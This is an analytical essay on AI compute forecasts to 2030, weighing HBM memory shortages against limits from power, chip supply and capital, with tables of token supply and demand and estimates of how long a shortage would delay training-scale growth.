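| Limit | Expected supply | Largest run, in FLOP |
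|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

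Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 GW. Epoch thought the American company with the most power available could gather about 8 GW for one run, spread over several sites.

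Epoch considered memory only as a factor in chip supply. It assumed that AI processor production would grow by 30–100% a year, in line with production of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix predicted that HBM demand would grow 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected output to grow 45% a year until 2028.

Counting finished chips instead of gigabytes leaves out the growth in memory per chip, which was about 50% a year between the H100 and the GB300. If HBM output grows 60% a year and memory per chip grows 50% a year, the number of chips can grow by only about 7% a year (1.6 ÷ 1.5). Total computing power would grow faster than that because each chip would be faster, but still far more slowly than it has.

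### What has changed since 2024

HBM supply grew much faster than those forecasts predicted, and the HBM market nearly doubled in value in 2025. Packaging capacity also grew faster than expected. TSMC had planned to expand it by 60% a year, which would have taken it from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 54,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that it reached 65,000 to 75,000.

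A shortage of chips looks fairly unlikely to prevent the training run forecast for 2030. Epoch estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about that many in total by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will reach about 870 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need just over 2% of them.

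Suppose instead that a memory shortage stops all growth in chip sales after 2026. Chip makers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in each of the next three years, and the world's total would still reach about 150 million. The run would then need 13% of them. In 2024, Epoch assumed that one company might own 10–40% of the world's chips and could use 80% of its share for training, or 8–32% of the total. So one of the larger companies could still do the run even if sales stayed flat. This estimate ignores chips that wear out or become too old to be worth running.

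The assumption about training may be too generous now that so many chips serve users. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's electricity use was split about equally among training, experiments and inference. If a company used a third of its chips for training instead of 80%, it could put only 3–13% of the world total into one run. That would leave very little margin in the flat-sales case, though a company could move chips from other work to training for a few months.

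Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* maintains its earlier view that growth can continue, arguing that existing trends in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can all last until 2030. It lists supply bottlenecks, such as chips and energy, among the things that could slow growth, along with regulation and a change in investors' mood. Memory again falls under chip supply.

### Supply and demand for tokens

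In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compared the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce with the number people wanted. Their throughput model of GB200 and GB300 racks treats memory separately from arithmetic. In the long run, token supply grows at the rate of memory bandwidth or arithmetic, whichever is slower. They expected supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year because arithmetic was the slower of the two.

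They estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, particularly for agents with long contexts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes newsletters of this kind as informal and opinionated, and as representing their authors' views rather than the organization's.

Nobody publishes total demand for tokens, so Emberson and Sevilla used several substitutes:

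- Google said that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products.
- Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both this figure and Google's had been growing about tenfold a year.
- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day.
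- Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6.

There are roughly 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. Emberson and Sevilla calculated that if all of those engineers used as many tokens as Meta's employees or Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The estimated supply at 128,000 input tokens per request was only 500 million a second, so the pair thought today's chips would struggle to meet that demand.

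But the demand figures assume 25,000 input tokens per request. If the same total goes into requests with 128,000 input tokens, far fewer of those tokens are output. The table below splits each total consistently, with all figures in millions of output tokens a second.

| | 8,000 input tokens | 25,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 130 | 46 | 9 |
| All providers | 570 | 200 | 40 |
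| Daily AI users among engineers, at Meta's rate | 430 | 150 | 30 |
| The same engineers, at Apple's limit | 12,000 | 4,100 | 820 |
| Estimated supply | 20,000 | 6,000 | 500 |

Only one estimate of demand exceeds supply, and it assumes that 14 million engineers all spend Apple's daily maximum on the longest requests. Even for those requests, use by all providers was a twelfth of supply. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year, and demand would catch up with supply in about 2.3 years, leading to a shortage in 2028.

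It could easily come sooner, because the supply estimate assumes that every GB200 and GB300 runs only Kimi. If a third of them serve users, supply falls to a third. Many users also want larger models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot does for Kimi's, and Emberson and Sevilla guess that half of OpenAI's price is profit, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run as Kimi. With both corrections, long-context supply drops to about 44 million output tokens a second, almost exactly what all providers were using. However, these racks provide only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, so older NVIDIA chips and other companies' chips would add to supply.

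The estimate of growth in demand is also weak. Google's total includes short search summaries, which a small model can write, and nobody outside the companies knows whether small or large models account for most of the growth. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, so some of the growth was a response to lower prices. At constant prices, demand would have grown by less than tenfold a year. Longer contexts, on the other hand, add to demand because each request needs more computation.

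Market behaviour suggests that supply was already tight in spring 2026. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models at other hours. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% during the year. Higher memory prices may explain part of that rise, since they add roughly 13% to the cost of a new data centre, but probably not all of it.

Emberson and Sevilla expect companies to respond by charging more for their largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users might lose little, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. Kimi, which is cheap, is about as far behind GPT-5.5 as GPT-5 is. Programmers would lose more than people asking for recipes if their agents failed more often on the weaker model.

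Long contexts may also be cheaper to serve on some closed models than on Kimi. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page listing its recent findings, includes a September 2026 test of four closed models. The wait for the first token grew with the square of the context length on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The estimate of 500 million tokens a second depends mostly on prefill arithmetic that grows with the square of the context length, so it may be too low for models like Claude. Waiting time is only indirect evidence, though, because a company can shorten it by using more chips for long prompts.

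### When the leading laboratories run out of room

A chip shortage matters less to a company that can take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, estimated how much of the world's AI computing power the leading developers used at the end of 2025.

OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 GW, which You converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using NVIDIA's chip specifications. Anthropic had at least a million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three had 20–30% of the computing power in operation, depending on how long chips take to install. Google and Meta owned about another third, but they used much of it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements. The five leading laboratories therefore probably used less than half of the total.

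You calls these estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual data. The main point would hold even if they were well off, because the laboratories' share was small enough that they could grow faster than the industry for several years.

As an illustration, You supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them, and that theirs quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

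This forecast accounts for memory only through its effect on the world's supply of chips, but slower chip production would bring the ceiling closer. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, like the quarterly chip sales that Epoch AI tracks, while the two companies still quadruple theirs, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year. It would reach 80% in just under three years, around the end of 2028 instead of late 2030.

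The memory shortage has not stopped Anthropic from growing. Its spending on computing was about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly due to double in the second. By the third quarter it was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. Some of that money went on existing chips. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the deal required no new HBM.

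### Forecasts that model memory separately

SemiAnalysis goes further than Epoch in modelling memory supply. Patel and colleagues describe a model that lists each AI chip's HBM type, number of stacks, capacity and bandwidth. The analysts can add up planned production to get the demand for HBM in bits, then compare it with each memory maker's wafers and capacity for making vertical connections. They also track prices for each generation of HBM.

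A model like this can show a shortage that a count of chips would miss, such as one caused by a new product with twice as much memory. But it forecasts components and revenue, and converting those into training runs or agent sessions would require a separate model. The public article omits the detailed figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues argued in SemiAnalysis that the DRAM industry had "hit a wall". They concluded that density was improving so slowly that makers could increase supply only by building factories. A planned new layout for memory cells would add at most 30% to density, about four years of progress at the recent rate. Patel and colleagues also expected shortages to raise prices more than in the past, when falling production costs offset part of each increase.

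That argument has held up well for prices but less well for HBM output, which manufacturers raised quickly the following year by converting ordinary DRAM lines. Slow progress in density matters more once few lines are left to convert.

Epoch has since begun to include memory in its main measure of inference capacity, using the index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agent work grew at that rate. If supply keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, demand growing tenfold a year gains on it by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, and the twelvefold gap takes more than three years to close. Epoch doesn't expect such fast growth to continue, however, and if supply grows 3.3-fold a year, the result is almost the same as before. Modelling memory separately has made the recent past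 look better for agents without much changing the longer forecast.

### Power and money as rival limits

The argument for power as the limit is mainly about how long the power supply takes to build. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that Epoch AI published in April 2025. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. The researchers thought a company could probably get the chips and the capital, but might not get the electricity.

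Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they run. By Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture equipment, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. But a new American power plant took five years on average to get a grid connection, a transmission line took about ten years to build, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. These delays are at least as long as those for a memory factory. A company can avoid some of them by generating its own power or spreading its chips over several regions.

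So far, power has not stopped the expansion either. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, more than the 6 GW that Epoch thought a single run would need in 2030. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. These totals cover many sites and all of each company's work, so they don't show that either could train one model on 6 GW. The record for computing power in a single data centre has also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI.

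If power is the limit, more HBM would not let a company run more chips, but it could help the company get more from each megawatt. That is why Artificial Analysis chose to count agents per megawatt. A shortage of computing capacity could push chip designs toward more memory or less, depending on its cause. A company short of power wants the most efficient chips it can buy, and for agents those tend to have plenty of memory, while a company short of HBM would prefer chips with less.

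Money may become scarce before either. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. They spent $156 billion in the first quarter, within 1% of its projection. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need to borrow, use up savings or sell shares to keep expanding.

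Expensive memory tightens the limit set by a company's budget, because the same money buys fewer chips. Money and memory both limit the company in that case, since cheaper memory would let it buy more chips. But if lenders lost confidence and budgets fell, memory could become plentiful without any new factories.

Different companies can also run into different limits at the same time. xAI had a whole data centre to rent out when Anthropic needed one. A start-up may have investors and electricity but no contract for HBM. A cloud company with a long-term memory agreement may be waiting for a grid connection, and Chinese companies face export controls on both chips and HBM. If HBM limits half of the world's new capacity and power limits the other half, 10% more HBM adds only 5% to total new capacity. Renting moves computing power to companies that need it, which reduces these mismatches, but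 it doesn't supply missing grid connections.

The next table lists the main forecasts and how each handles memory.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Method | Stated uncertainty | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are feasible by 2030 | Projected supply for each of four limits | Chips allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Within chip supply |
| September 2024 | Patel and colleagues | DRAM keeps falling behind processors | Trends in density and cost, and makers' plans | Not expressed as a range | On its own |
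| April 2025 | Epoch AI, reported by PYMNTS | The leading supercomputer needs 9 GW in June 2030 | Extrapolation | Depends on past trends continuing | Within chip supply |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory remains the bottleneck in chip production through 2027 | Estimated use of each component | No range for the date | On its own |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Two laboratories could use 80% of computing power within five years | Power capacity, spending and chip sales | "More tentative" than usual | Left out |
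| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Demand for tokens outgrows supply | Throughput model and substitutes for demand | "Highly uncertain" | On its own |
| November 2026 | Li | Growth in agent capacity slows from 4.6-fold a year | Index of chip performance and chip sales | 4.2 to 5.1 for past growth | On its own |

Most of these forecasts come from one organization, and several use the same estimates of chip sales. If those estimates are wrong, those forecasts will all be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts. The forecasts that leave memory out or count it within chip supply also can't distinguish a slowdown in chip production for everybody from continued growth in production of new chips that have too little memory for long contexts. The second case is a real possibility because NVIDIA's Rubin can do far more arithmetic than the GB300 but has hardly any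 more HBM.

### How long a delay a shortage would cause

If computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of *F* is

log(*F*) ÷ log(*g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.4-fold | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
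| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |

Slowing from 3.4-fold to 2.5-fold annual growth would delay a hundredfold increase by about 15 months. The first rate is for all the chips in the world and the second is for the chips sold each quarter, but the difference hardly matters here because the total eventually grows at the same rate as sales. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 13 million sold that year, the total would reach 2 billion in nearly five years if sales grew 2.5-fold a year, about as long as if the total itself grew at that rate.

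A temporary shortage costs less. If growth slows from *g* to *h* for *T* years and then recovers, the permanent delay is

*T* × (1 − log(*h*) ÷ log(*g*)).

For a shortage that lasts through 2026 and 2027 and cuts growth from 3.4-fold to 2.5-fold, this gives a delay of 2 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.5 years. If the shortage lasted five years, as SK Hynix's forecast that it will last until 2030 suggests, the delay would be about 15 months. Both estimates may be too high, because they include any slowdown that has other causes and leave out any catch-up growth afterwards. After earlier shortages, memory makers built too much, and a glut of HBM could let chip makers recover some of the lost time.

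A half-year delay like this is much smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's 2024 forecast of chip supply. The forecast ranges from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a factor of 50, which equals 2.8 years of progress at fourfold growth a year. Epoch's middle estimate for chips, 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, was also 4.5 times what its forecast for 2030 required, a margin of about 13 months at the same growth rate.

A shortage has a larger effect on prices. If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 16-fold over two years of slower supply growth, compared with 8.7-fold at the faster rate. Each chip would have to do 1.85 times as much work to make up the difference. Better software could make that possible, since speculative decoding alone raises throughput by 60–100% when bandwidth is the limit, but most large companies probably use it already.

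The forecasts would need a bigger change if growth stayed slow until the leading laboratories could no longer expand faster than world production. A laboratory whose computing power quadruples each year gains a factor of 100 in 3.3 years. Once world production limits its growth, the same gain would take 4.2 years if production allowed threefold growth a year, and 5.0 years if a lasting memory shortage held growth to 2.5-fold. With the shortage, the gain would take 20 months longer than at the laboratory's old pace, and memory would account for about half of that delay.
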